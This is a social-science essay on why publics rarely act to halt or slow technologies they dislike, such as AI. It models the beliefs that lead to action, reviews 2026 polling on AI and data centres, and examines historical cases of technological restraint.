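# Why societies fail to halt or slow transformative technologies that most people do not want

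## What must a person believe before acting against an unwanted technology?

A society can adopt a technology that most of its members say they would rather see slowed, limited or left unbuilt. Political scientists, economists and social psychologists have each studied part of how this happens, mostly through research on voting and protest. They all start from the observation that many people who object to something never act against it.

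Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do tasks which otherwise require human thought, is the current case. In September 2026, 64 percent of US adults said that AI was developing too quickly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). If US adults behave like other publics, few will act on that view. *Collective Action* (Klandermans, 2015), an encyclopedia article on why people protest, reports that even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few percent of a population.

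In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 nuclear missiles in several European member states, which sparked a mass peace movement, according to EBSCO's *Europeans Demonstrate Against Nuclear Weapons*. Millions of Dutch citizens sent their government postcards opposing the planned cruise missiles, according to a research grant summary on Grantome. NATO still began installing the missiles in other member states in 1983.

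*Transformative technologies*, such as AI and nuclear missiles, change work, power or daily life across a whole society, including for people who never chose them. A family that lives beside a missile launch site is on an enemy's target list no matter how it voted. *Restraint* means any deliberate halt, delay or limit on developing or using a technology. People who want restraint may want to halt a technology, slow it or shape it. Halting stops a technology, or some kind of it, for good or until its makers meet a condition. Slowing lets development continue but makes the technology arrive later. Shaping lets it go ahead in another form, or under limits on who may use it and for what. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, grouped versions of all three together: cutting the general speed of progress, moving effort from risky work to other work, and halting categories of work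 until strong confidence in their safety is possible.

The same measure can halt one technology and slow another. In June 2026 Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause construction of new data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, until Congress passed laws against AI's dangers. The bill had not become law by November, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* It would halt the construction of data centres but only slow AI, which could continue in the existing ones.

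### The chain of conditions

Suppose a new technology would leave someone worse off. Before she tries to restrain it, five things normally have to hold:

1. She knows that people are developing the technology, and roughly what it is for.
2. She expects it to work, and soon enough to matter.
3. She prefers that it not go ahead, or not in its present form.
4. She believes that action, her own or a group's, could change the outcome.
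5. She finds her part in that action worth what it costs her.

The order of these beliefs matters because someone who has never heard of a technology can't expect it to work, and someone who expects it to fail has little reason to wonder how to stop it.

Klandermans and Oegema's 1987 study of the Dutch peace movement offers a precedent. They found that people stayed away from a mass demonstration for one of four reasons: they had no sympathy for the movement, nobody had tried to recruit them, they lacked the motivation, or something stood in their way. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010), revisiting the study, noted that nobody the organisers had failed to reach took part. This supports the knowledge condition only by analogy, because these people lacked news of the demonstration, not of the missiles. The 1987 chain also starts later than the one above, because Klandermans and Oegema could assume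 that people had heard of cruise missiles and believed they would fly. Neither assumption is safe for a technology still in the laboratory.

Three beliefs, or gaps in belief, break the chain that leads to action at different points. *Ignorance* is not knowing that a technology is being developed, or what it is meant to do, and it breaks the chain at the start. *Scepticism* is knowing of a technology but doubting that it will work, or will work soon enough to matter. *Fatalism* is expecting a technology to work but believing that nothing can stop or slow it. A fatalist may know a great deal about the technology, fear it and want it gone, but she does not believe that action could change the outcome.

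Psychologists call the belief that action would change an outcome efficacy. Anspach and Draguljić (2025), in *Efficacy and Action*, describe it as the opposite of fatalism on a scale of how much control people think they have. They separate self-efficacy, a person's belief that she can take the action needed to produce an outcome, from group efficacy, the belief among members of a group that they can reach their goals by acting together. *Perceived efficacy* is how strongly a person holds either belief.

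In practice people mix a sense of personal powerlessness with fatalism. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears that self-driving trucks will take his job, told the Associated Press about AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," and then, "It's going to evolve." The first remark is about his own influence and could be true of almost anyone. The second is fatalism, because it implies that truck drivers acting together, voters, and Congress can't make a difference either.

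### A simple model

The conditions fit into one comparison. A person acts if

q × d × H > c

where q is the chance that the technology works, d is the change in the chance of stopping it if she acts, H is the harm she expects if it works and goes ahead, and c is the cost to her of acting. The product on the left is the harm she can expect to prevent. Economists use the same form for voting. In Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan (2007), in *Voting as a Rational Choice*, a person votes if pB exceeds c, where p is the chance that a single vote decides the election and B is the benefit of the preferred candidate's winning. Here d takes the place of p, and q × H takes the place of B.

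Scepticism lowers q and fatalism lowers d. A person who likes or doesn't mind the technology has an H of zero or less. An ignorant person has no values for these variables and never makes the comparison.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million office workers face a technology that would cost each of them $50,000 in earnings if it works. They believe it has an 80 percent chance of working. If they all campaigned against it, the chance of stopping it would rise by 20 percentage points, and each would spend $100 in time and travel. Assume for now that they can make a binding agreement, so either everyone campaigns or nobody does. Each worker's expected gain from the campaign is 0.8 × 0.2 × $50,000, or $8,000, which exceeds the $100 cost, so they campaign.

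The same people would stay at home if they held either of two other beliefs. If they are sceptics who give the technology a half-percent chance of succeeding, the product falls to $50. If they are fatalists who think the whole campaign would shift the odds by a tenth of a percentage point, it falls to $40. An observer counting people in the street could not tell the two groups apart, even though sceptics expect the technology to fail and fatalists expect it to succeed.

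Milder doubts can also prevent action when a person holds both. A worker who puts q at 10 percent but keeps d at 20 points has $1,000 at stake, and one who keeps q at 80 percent but puts d at a single point has $400. Both would campaign, but a worker who holds both doubts has $50 at stake and would not. A public with few outright sceptics or fatalists may therefore still do nothing.

All of this can hold even if the beliefs are true. Many technologies do fail, and d can actually be low, because organised interests outweigh a scattered majority or because rival firms and states will build the technology anyway.

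People can also set d too low by counting only a permanent halt as success. Grace suspects that people habitually treat any pressure towards AI as if it were unlimited, so that a delay which can't last forever counts as no delay, though she admits this diagnosis may be unfair. In the model, someone who wants a technology slowed should read d as the change in the chance of a delay, and H as the harm the delay would spare her. This d may be well above zero even when the chance of a permanent halt is close to zero.

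### The obstacle that remains

The example depended on a binding agreement, which real publics rarely have. Without one, each worker decides alone. If the campaign's 20 points divide evenly among a million people, one person's d is 0.0000002. Her expected gain from campaigning is then 0.8 × 0.0000002 × $50,000, or less than one cent, and she would have to spend $100 to get it. Each worker therefore does better by staying at home whatever the others do, even though each would be $7,900 better off in expectation if all campaigned.

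This is a *collective action problem*, a situation in which all would gain if all acted, but each does better by leaving the effort to others. The economist Mancur Olson gave the argument its standard form in 1965. Campaigns usually seek collective goods, such as a law against pollution, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to win them. A person who thinks only of her own gains and losses will therefore free-ride. Voters face the same problem. Edlin and colleagues calculate that in a close election with a million voters, someone to whom the result is worth $10,000 can expect to gain less than ten cents by voting.

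Like the fatalist, the free rider does not act, but her reason is different. She may be fully informed, sure that the technology will work, and confident that a million people could stop it. Her group efficacy is high, but her self-efficacy is low because she correctly believes that her own participation would make little difference. Better information about the technology will not change her mind.

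Field experiments suggest that people sometimes do less when they expect others to do more. For *Free-Riding for Future* (2021), Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert recruited 1,510 potential climate protesters in the four largest German cities two weeks before a protest. They asked each person how many of the others they expected to attend, used randomly assigned information to shift those expectations, and asked afterwards who had gone. They estimated that a rise of one percentage point in expected turnout lowered the average probability of going by 0.67 percentage points. In *Political Activists as Freeriders*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues found an effect in the same direction among canvassers for a major European party during a national election. When canvassers learned that more of their peers were canvassing than they had believed, they planned to do less and did less.

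Klandermans describes the opposite effect: people who expect a small turnout see no point in going, which makes the turnout small. Both effects can occur if one more person adds little to a crowd that is either too small to be noticed or already large enough. The University of Hamburg (2023), in its notice of the published climate study, reports that some people are more likely to join medium-sized demonstrations than large ones, which is consistent with this explanation. The experiments are the stronger evidence because they assigned information at random, but they studied an established movement and an established party. If nobody has yet organised against a technology, its opponents are probably closer to the case Klandermans describes, where the fear of being alone keeps people at home.

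### Why some people act anyway

Olson's argument explains inaction well, but it does not easily explain why millions of Dutch people sent those postcards. His solution was selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person takes part. But someone has to fund them, and each person would rather leave that to others too. The evidence for them is also weak. Finkel and Muller (1998), in *Rational choice and the dynamics of collective political action*, followed the same West Germans over time and found that money and social pressure had little influence on who protested.

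Another answer is duty. In 1968, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term D, for citizen duty, to the voter's calculation. In the model above, a person would then act if q × d × H + D exceeds c, so a strong enough sense of duty would lead her to act even if d were zero. The retrospective *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting* (2006) acknowledges the worry that such a term may make voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology. Edlin and colleagues also object that a fixed satisfaction from voting can't explain why turnout rises in close elections.

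The evidence for identity is more direct. Klandermans (2002), in *How group identification helps to overcome the dilemma of collective action*, drew on studies of older people in the Netherlands, South African citizens and Dutch farmers. In all three, people who identified more strongly with their group took more part in politics or protest on its behalf. The farmers' study, which followed people over time, suggested that protest also strengthened identification. Identity can also work against protest. Many supporters of the Dutch campaign against cruise missiles were Christian Democrats, whose party was in the government that favoured the missiles, so they had to choose which loyalty mattered more.

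Other people protest to express a view, whether or not anyone in power will listen. Duty, identity and expression can all motivate people who don't believe that acting will make much difference. A fatalist can march because her friends are marching or because she could not respect herself otherwise, but someone who doesn't know about the technology can't protest against it for these reasons.

People who know how unlikely they are to change a result may also try to change it because they care about others. Edlin and colleagues suppose that a candidate's victory is worth $10 to each citizen and that a third of the population votes. In their close election, a single vote then has an expected value to the public of $250, and a voter who values a stranger's dollar at ten cents should vote if it costs her less than $25. The size of the electorate does not affect this calculation, because in a larger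 electorate her vote is less likely to decide the result, but the result affects more people.

In the invented example, a worker who counts her colleagues' losses at ten cents on the dollar faces an H of about $5 billion. With d still at 0.0000002, the product is $800, and she campaigns. If she were a sceptic with the earlier numbers, the product would drop to $5, and if she were a fatalist, it would drop to $4. Her beliefs therefore decide whether she campaigns, whereas they hardly matter for a purely selfish worker, who stays at home even when all her beliefs are accurate. The even split of the campaign's effect is a guess, though, and a less reliable one for protests than for elections, where somebody counts the votes and a single vote can in principle change the result.

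Survey research from West Germany fits this picture fairly well. *Personal Influence, Collective Rationality, and Mass Political Action* (Finkel, Muller and Opp, 1989) found that belief in one's own influence helped explain both legal and illegal protest. Such surveys asked about past protests, but as Finkel and Muller pointed out, a person's expectations today can't explain what she did last year. Their own study over time avoided this problem and still found that people took part more when they wanted the collective goal and thought participation was important.

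It is less clear whether anyone can produce that belief on purpose. Anspach and Draguljić ran two online experiments, with 685 and 852 people, in which invented organisations campaigned on plastic pollution or children's education. Messages about what one person or one group had achieved raised people's sense of efficacy most. But far more people said they would donate, volunteer or sign than did so when they had a real chance, and the messages changed behaviour only in limited contexts. The condition about cost applies only when people are asked to actually give something, which a survey question about their intentions doesn't do.

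## Do most people object, and to what exactly?

Surveys can measure the third condition in the chain, that a person would prefer a technology not to go ahead, or not in its present form. Pollsters have asked Americans this about AI in dozens of ways, and the size of the majority that objects depends on the question. People may object to the pace of development, to the lack of rules, to particular uses, or to anyone building machines more capable than humans. Campaigners often treat these objections as one, although someone who wants AI kept out of parole hearings may be happy for it to advance as fast as possible.

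### Pace

Pollsters usually ask whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace. In a Fox News poll from January 2026, 59 percent said too fast, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, report that 63 percent gave that answer when the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults in February. In YouGov's polls for The Economist, 71 percent said too fast from 9 to 11 May (YouGov, 2026), as did 65 percent of 1,604 adult citizens from 29 May to 1 June (YouGov, 2026). The 64 percent that Labow reported came from interviews with 2,140 adults that the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC conducted from 24 to 28 September.

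| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, in RealClearPolling | January | 59 | 33 | 6 |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 17–23 February | 63 | 19 | 2 |
| YouGov | 9–11 May | 71 | 27 | 2 |
| YouGov | 29 May–1 June | 65 | 22 | 1 |
| Labow | 24–28 September | 64 | about 25 | 8 |

The two YouGov polls were taken only three weeks apart but differ by six points, most likely because they offered different answer options. In the earlier poll, the three answers add up to 100 percent, which suggests that respondents couldn't say they were unsure. In the later one, 12 percent chose none of the three. If half of those people would have said "too fast" when pressed, the gap would disappear. Pew also let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly.

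In Labow's poll, majorities of both parties, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast. But people who think so may still want the technology. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports a poll of 2,051 adults taken from 16 to 18 September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development and very few wanted to stop it completely.

### Harm and benefit

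Fewer people think that AI is bad on balance than think it is moving too fast. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 39 percent said that AI does more harm than good, 9 percent said more good than harm, and 52 percent said equal amounts of both. The 39 percent is up from 31 percent in 2025 but about the same as in 2023, so these figures don't clearly show a steady turn against AI. Gottfried and colleagues asked about the next 20 years and found that 40 percent expected AI to have a negative effect on society, 16 percent a positive one, and 31 percent an equal mixture.

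A majority gives a negative answer when a poll offers no middle option. Between 9 and 13 October 2026, ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 percent said bad and 42 percent said good. Opinion may have worsened by October, and this question was about the present rather than the next two decades. Still, the simplest reading is that many people see both harm and benefit, and lean towards harm if they have to choose.

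They are also less worried about themselves than about everyone else. In the Pew survey, 31 percent expected AI to affect them badly, while 40 percent expected it to harm society. In the October poll, people split almost evenly on whether AI was good or bad for them personally. Part of the objection to AI is therefore on other people's behalf, and that part can lead to action only among people who care enough about what happens to strangers. Someone who expects no harm to herself, and thinks only of herself, has no reason to act, even if a campaign could easily succeed.

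### Rules

The second objection is that governments have let AI develop without enough regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked adults in two surveys whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. In February and March, 65 percent of 1,330 adults said too little (*Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, 2026). In June and July, 68 percent of 1,320 adults said too little, and only 8 percent said too much (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The rise is small enough to be chance. By party, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans wanted more regulation.

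Some people who like AI share this objection. In the spring survey, 43 percent of those who expected AI's effect on the country to be "very positive" also said the government had done too little. They may think of AI as most people think of medicines, as something they want but also want tested.

Public Citizen's *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026) lists many other polls on regulation. Public Citizen is an advocacy group that wants such a crackdown, so its choice of polls and its summaries of them warrant some caution. In the most lopsided result on its list, 97 percent of Americans agreed in September 2025 that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Respondents could agree with that without accepting any tradeoff, and while still favoring almost any policy. But in the same survey, which Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies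 Project, 80 percent said the government should maintain rules for safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly.

Other questions make caution almost impossible to reject. In July 2024 the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, asked voters to choose between a "careful, controlled approach" that would keep dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving as fast as possible so that the United States would be first to get extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of both Democrats and Republicans chose the careful approach, but voters could not reject it without also seeming to accept that terrorists might get dangerous tools.

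In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults, the question included a reason for each position. Fifty-nine percent said that AI should be strictly regulated because of its potential risks, and 25 percent preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation. The 59 percent figure is probably a better guide to how many people want strict rules than the figures of 75 or 80 percent, although the sample was drawn from online volunteers and weighted to match the population. People can also want the government to regulate AI without trusting it to do so well. Two-thirds of the people in the Pew survey had little or no confidence that it could.

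### Particular uses

People often object more strongly to particular uses of AI than to AI in general. Rutgers asked about its use in decisions on hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Depending on the decision, between 45 and 54 percent said AI should play no part. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision. Yet 72 percent of the same respondents had used at least one major AI tool. Some people, then, are content to use AI themselves but object to having it make decisions about them.

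People object even more to AI weapons. According to Public Citizen, the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation found in February 2026 that only 21 percent of Americans supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. By contrast, 57 percent of respondents in Annenberg's spring survey expected AI to do good in medical research. A general halt to AI would stop that research along with the weapons, which may be one reason few people ask for it.

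Opposition to data centres, the physically visible part of AI, grew quickly. In Annenberg's surveys, the share of people who opposed new ones in their area rose from 49 to 61 percent between early spring and summer 2026. Most respondents took part in both rounds, so the increase reflects people changing their minds rather than a different sample. By the October poll, 72 percent opposed one in their own community.

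This is weak evidence of growing opposition to AI in general. Over the same four months, Annenberg found no clear change in the share of people who expected AI to harm the country or the share who wanted more regulation. The reasons people give are mostly about the buildings. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, which its researchers describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), 65 percent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28 percent of respondents mentioned environmental damage, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry.

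In October, 66 percent also opposed building data centres anywhere in the United States, so nuisance to neighbours can't be the whole explanation. But water and electricity are national worries too, and people may oppose data centres for those reasons rather than because of AI. Blocking data centres restrains AI whatever the opponents' motives, so a campaign against a technology can recruit people who don't object to the technology itself.

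### Superhuman AI

The most sweeping objection is to building any AI more capable than people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, released the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing *superintelligence*, meaning AI that outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The institute also published a poll that it had paid for alongside the statement.

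Public Citizen reports that 57 percent of adults in that poll opposed developing "expert-level AI" under current conditions. This group was made up of the 17 percent who thought nobody should ever develop it and the 40 percent who wanted a halt until developers had proved it controllable and safe. Of all the adults polled, 64 percent wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proved it safe, and 5 percent wanted development to go as quickly as possible.

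How much of this is support for a ban depends on what respondents think proof of safety would involve. Someone who expects engineers to demonstrate safety within a couple of years is asking for a delay, while someone who thinks no test could ever prove the safety of a machine cleverer than its testers is in effect asking for a permanent ban. Both can give the same answer, as can people who have never thought about how safety would be proved. This helps to reconcile the poll with CBS News's finding that very few people would stop AI completely. Only the 17 percent clearly want expert-level AI never to exist, and some of them may be content with today's AI.

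The sponsor had an interest in a high figure, so support for a conditional halt would be easier to trust if a news organisation had found it with its own wording. News organisations have paid for polls on a related question, whether people think advanced AI could kill everyone. In the late May poll for The Economist, YouGov tested AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim, without naming him, that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence. Twenty-two percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed. In the October poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. That is a weaker claim, because a high risk falls short of certainty.

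People who fear extinction are a minority on either measure. Even if everyone who saw a high risk of extinction also rejected expert-level AI under current conditions, they would account for only 33 of the 57 percentage points of opposition, so a good part of it probably comes from people with other fears. In October, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. A government could reduce either danger without forbidding superintelligence, and some of these people might then stop demanding a halt.

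### Other countries

Almost all of these polls are American, and other publics may not feel the same. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025, asking how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Support for regulation was strong in all seven countries, highest in China, the United Kingdom and the United States, and lowest in South Africa and India.

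Lundgren and Tallberg then ran an experiment in which each respondent compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. This randomization isolated each feature's effect on people's choices. Across the seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much.

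This preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and modest in India. In China it was too weak to distinguish from chance, even though Chinese respondents were among the strongest supporters of regulation. People can evidently want the state to govern AI without wanting it to slow AI down, so support for "regulation" is poor evidence that a public wants a slowdown. Chinese respondents also preferred national rules to international ones, and Americans had no clear preference. This makes it less likely that public opinion will push the two leading AI powers into a joint agreement.

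In the same experiment, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety over innovation less strongly than everyone else did. They are also the people most likely to advise governments and run companies, which may help explain why majorities do not get their way.

### How much the objection weighs

A majority of Americans meets the third condition if restraint means slowing or shaping AI, but only a minority does if it means a permanent halt. Whether they act on this view depends partly on *salience*, how much weight people give an issue when they vote, give money or protest.

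People prepare for AI even as they want it slowed, which may be a sign that their objection carries little weight. In March 2026, according to Public Citizen, Ipsos found that 66 percent of Americans agreed that AI's development needs to slow down, and 76 percent felt that people need to keep up with its advancement. The two shares add up to 142 percent, so at least 42 percent must have agreed with both. These views are compatible, because slowing AI takes a decision by governments or companies, whereas a worker can keep up by herself if that decision never comes. In the Rutgers survey, 31 percent of employed adults said that their job required them to use AI. Someone in such a job could sincerely want a slowdown and still spend her evenings on an AI course rather than campaigning.

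Asking people whether an issue is important measures its salience poorly, because they can call any number of issues important. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times, but they did not have to say whether it was more important than the price of food. An election forces voters to weigh issues against each other, and the midterms of November 2026 were the first in which AI played a large part. Opposition to data centres was one of the campaign's most discussed topics, alongside approval of President Trump, the cost of living and corruption, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). In exit polls, more than half of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote, but did not rank them as the most important issue,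 according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

It is harder to say whether the issue changed who won. Newsweek counted 13 strong supporters of AI among the 15 House Republicans who lost their seats. That number means little without the share of such supporters among the Republicans who kept theirs, especially since Republicans in Congress tend to favour building data centres. In the August survey, opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after adjustment for partisanship, ideology and demographic differences. But many Democratic candidates campaigned against data centres, and people who already planned to vote for them may have adopted the position from them.

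Voters who care most about AI itself also have trouble finding someone to vote for. In Labow's poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job. In the ABC News poll in October, 49 percent trusted neither. Annenberg asked in the spring whether Kamala Harris would have done better or worse than Trump in eight policy areas, and "about the same" was a more common answer on AI regulation than on any other. Voters can't easily punish a party for its AI policy if they expect the other party's to be no better.

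Ballot measures avoid this difficulty, because each puts a single question to voters and someone else has already done the organising. In November voters approved 40 of 41 measures that Talking Points Memo describes as limiting data centre construction, including an outright ban in Ohio and a 180-day moratorium in Maine. These votes are better evidence than any poll that people will act on an objection when they only have to vote. But the measures were about buildings, and someone who voted for a ban to protect her water supply may have no opinion about how fast AI should advance.

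## How often have societies stopped or slowed a technology?

In *The Futility of Prohibition*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past 1,000 years, counting only official injunctions by a nation, a culture or a religious group. He found about 40. Few outlived the normal life of the technology they banned, and he concludes that bans only delay technologies. He would probably expect Ohio's ban on new data centres not to last, though nobody yet knows whether it will.

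A single lasting success would refute the fatalist claim that restraint always fails, and there are several candidates. It is much harder to say how often restraint succeeds, or whether a technology that stopped did so because people opposed it.

### Collections of cases

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has looked in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. A firm that drops a product because it would lose money doesn't count.

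*Incentivized technologies not pursued*, by AI Impacts, includes three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works. The group estimates the value forgone at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century for geoengineering, and at a similar amount in total for the challenge trials that nobody ran early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

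In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) drew lessons from all three, relying heavily on research by his colleague Jeffrey Heninger. Korzekwa puts most weight on social norms, especially when regulators enforce them. He thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers with COVID-19 in defiance of medical ethics, it would have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps its business. Regulators have reason to be cautious because the public blames them for an approval that goes badly and barely notices a refusal that leads to deaths.

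Korzekwa also argues that blocking the use of a technology slows its development. Producers usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and protest reduced the number of new plants, which gave producers fewer chances to learn. Opponents could then correctly say that nuclear power was expensive.

His biggest doubt about the cases is whether anyone was tempted to go ahead. An earlier vaccine would have been worth a great deal to the world, but Pfizer might have earned little more from it. A society can forgo a trillion dollars even when no firm or government could have collected more than a small fraction of it.

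Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, surveyed a wider range of technologies, including weapons, vehicles and computer networks, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). By his count, states started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust". The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, but nobody built it. Maas said in an online comment that his longer list had about 160 candidate cases.

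Some of these cases were not deliberate restraint. For centuries, English investors avoided mechanical sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas also suggests that electric cars lost to petrol cars in the early 1900s because buyers found petrol cars more masculine, but weak batteries are at least as good an explanation. In a later version of the essay, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, Maas says that many cases need further analysis and that the record should make people only slightly more optimistic.

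### The American supersonic airliner

In the 1960s the US government paid Boeing to develop a supersonic transport (SST), an airliner that would fly faster than sound. Britain and France were building Concorde, and the Soviet Union was building the Tu-144. Boeing and its workers stood to gain, and President Nixon wanted the plane to keep the US ahead in technology. Senator William Proxmire objected to the cost, and environmentalists objected to engine noise, possible damage to the ozone layer, and the sonic boom, a pressure wave that people on the ground hear as a bang.

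On 18 March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to end funding for the supersonic transport (SST), according to American Heritage. Six days later the Senate voted 51 to 46 against restoring $134 million for two prototypes (League of Conservation Voters, *1971 Scorecard Vote*, 1971). The administration tried again in May and lost 58 to 37 (The Press, *S.S.T. Vote*, 1971).

The SST project had already survived technical setbacks and hostile government reviews under three presidents. *Advice and Dissent*, a history of scientists' part in the dispute, says that widespread public opposition to paying for an uneconomic plane that would also be a nuisance finally halted it. American Heritage argues that the SST might have survived if, by then, the government had spent more money on it and more jobs had been at stake. Even so, HistoryLink reports that Boeing laid off 7,500 workers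 at once.

The cancellation of the American supersonic airliner is a poor example of a society giving up a valuable technology, because the airliner may not have been valuable. According to American Heritage, the cancellation saved the country from a commercial disaster. Concorde flew, but only British Airways and Air France bought it, and they retired it in 2003.

The United States also banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, after surveys found public concern about noise (Maharishi, *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land*, 2026). In July 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed replacing the ban with a limit on the strength of sonic booms at ground level (National Law Review, *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights*, 2026). Pilots could meet the limit by choosing speeds and heights at which the atmosphere bends the boom back upwards. The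 House passed a similar bill in March, but the FAA must still write noise rules for take-off and landing before airlines can carry passengers (Free Times, *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land*, 2026). If the proposal becomes law, people who objected to the noise will lose the speed ban after 53 years but keep most of the quiet they wanted.

### Austria's Zwentendorf nuclear plant

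Austria finished its first nuclear power station in 1978, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, but never switched it on. The electricity companies, industry and the trade unions wanted the plant, while local residents, students, conservationists and some scientists opposed it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky called a referendum that he expected to win and hinted that he would resign if he lost.

On 5 November 1978, 50.5 percent voted against the plant, a margin of about 30,000 votes in more than three million. Some of them probably voted against Kreisky rather than the reactor, so his threat may have decided the outcome. Parliament banned nuclear power that December. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election. The owners maintained the plant for years in the hope of a reversal, but the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 ended that hope. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into constitutional law, where it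 remains in 2026.

*Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023), Heninger's case study of nuclear power, shows how differently neighbouring countries treated the same technology. After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a plan to produce most of the country's electricity from nuclear power, without a public or parliamentary debate, and nuclear power now supplies about 70 percent of it. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and again in 2011, after Fukushima. In Germany and the United States, campaigns against single plants grew into national movements. Heninger concludes that small groups can block individual projects and build on those victories.

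Governments can also reverse phase-outs. The study listed Belgium among the countries abandoning nuclear power, but its parliament repealed the phase-out law in 2025. Giving up nuclear power is expensive and causes more deaths from dirtier air, which partly explains why governments reconsider.

### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Scientists make genetically modified (GM) crops by inserting genes into plants, for instance to help them resist insects. American farmers began planting them widely in 1996. Monsanto and a few other seed companies stood to gain a second large market in Europe, where environmental groups, consumer organisations and many farmers opposed the crops. The opposition grew within about three years, partly because mad cow disease, though unrelated to GM crops, had made Europeans distrust official assurances about food.

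The European Union stopped approving new GM crops in 1998. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the freeze at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006, but the EU had already resumed approvals by then. Resuming approvals made little difference to farming. In 2015 the EU let each member state ban cultivation on its own territory, and more than half banned it in all or part of their territory. European farmers still grow only one GM crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, most of it in Spain.

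Europe restricts growing GM crops much more than using them in food production. It imports millions of tonnes of GM soya every year to feed its livestock. Its restraint on crops made with older GM techniques has lasted almost thirty years, but it may relax its rules for gene editing, a newer technique. In December 2025 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of the GM rules, on the grounds that conventional breeding could have produced the same changes.

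### Human cloning and heritable gene editing

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Governments soon feared that someone would clone a person, and dozens of countries banned it. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. Churches, scientists and most of the public objected to it, and hardly anyone stood to gain from it, because infertile couples already had other treatments and most cloned animal embryos died. Nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a human baby. The obstacle is not purely technical, since Chinese scientists cloned monkeys in 2018 with a version of the Dolly method.

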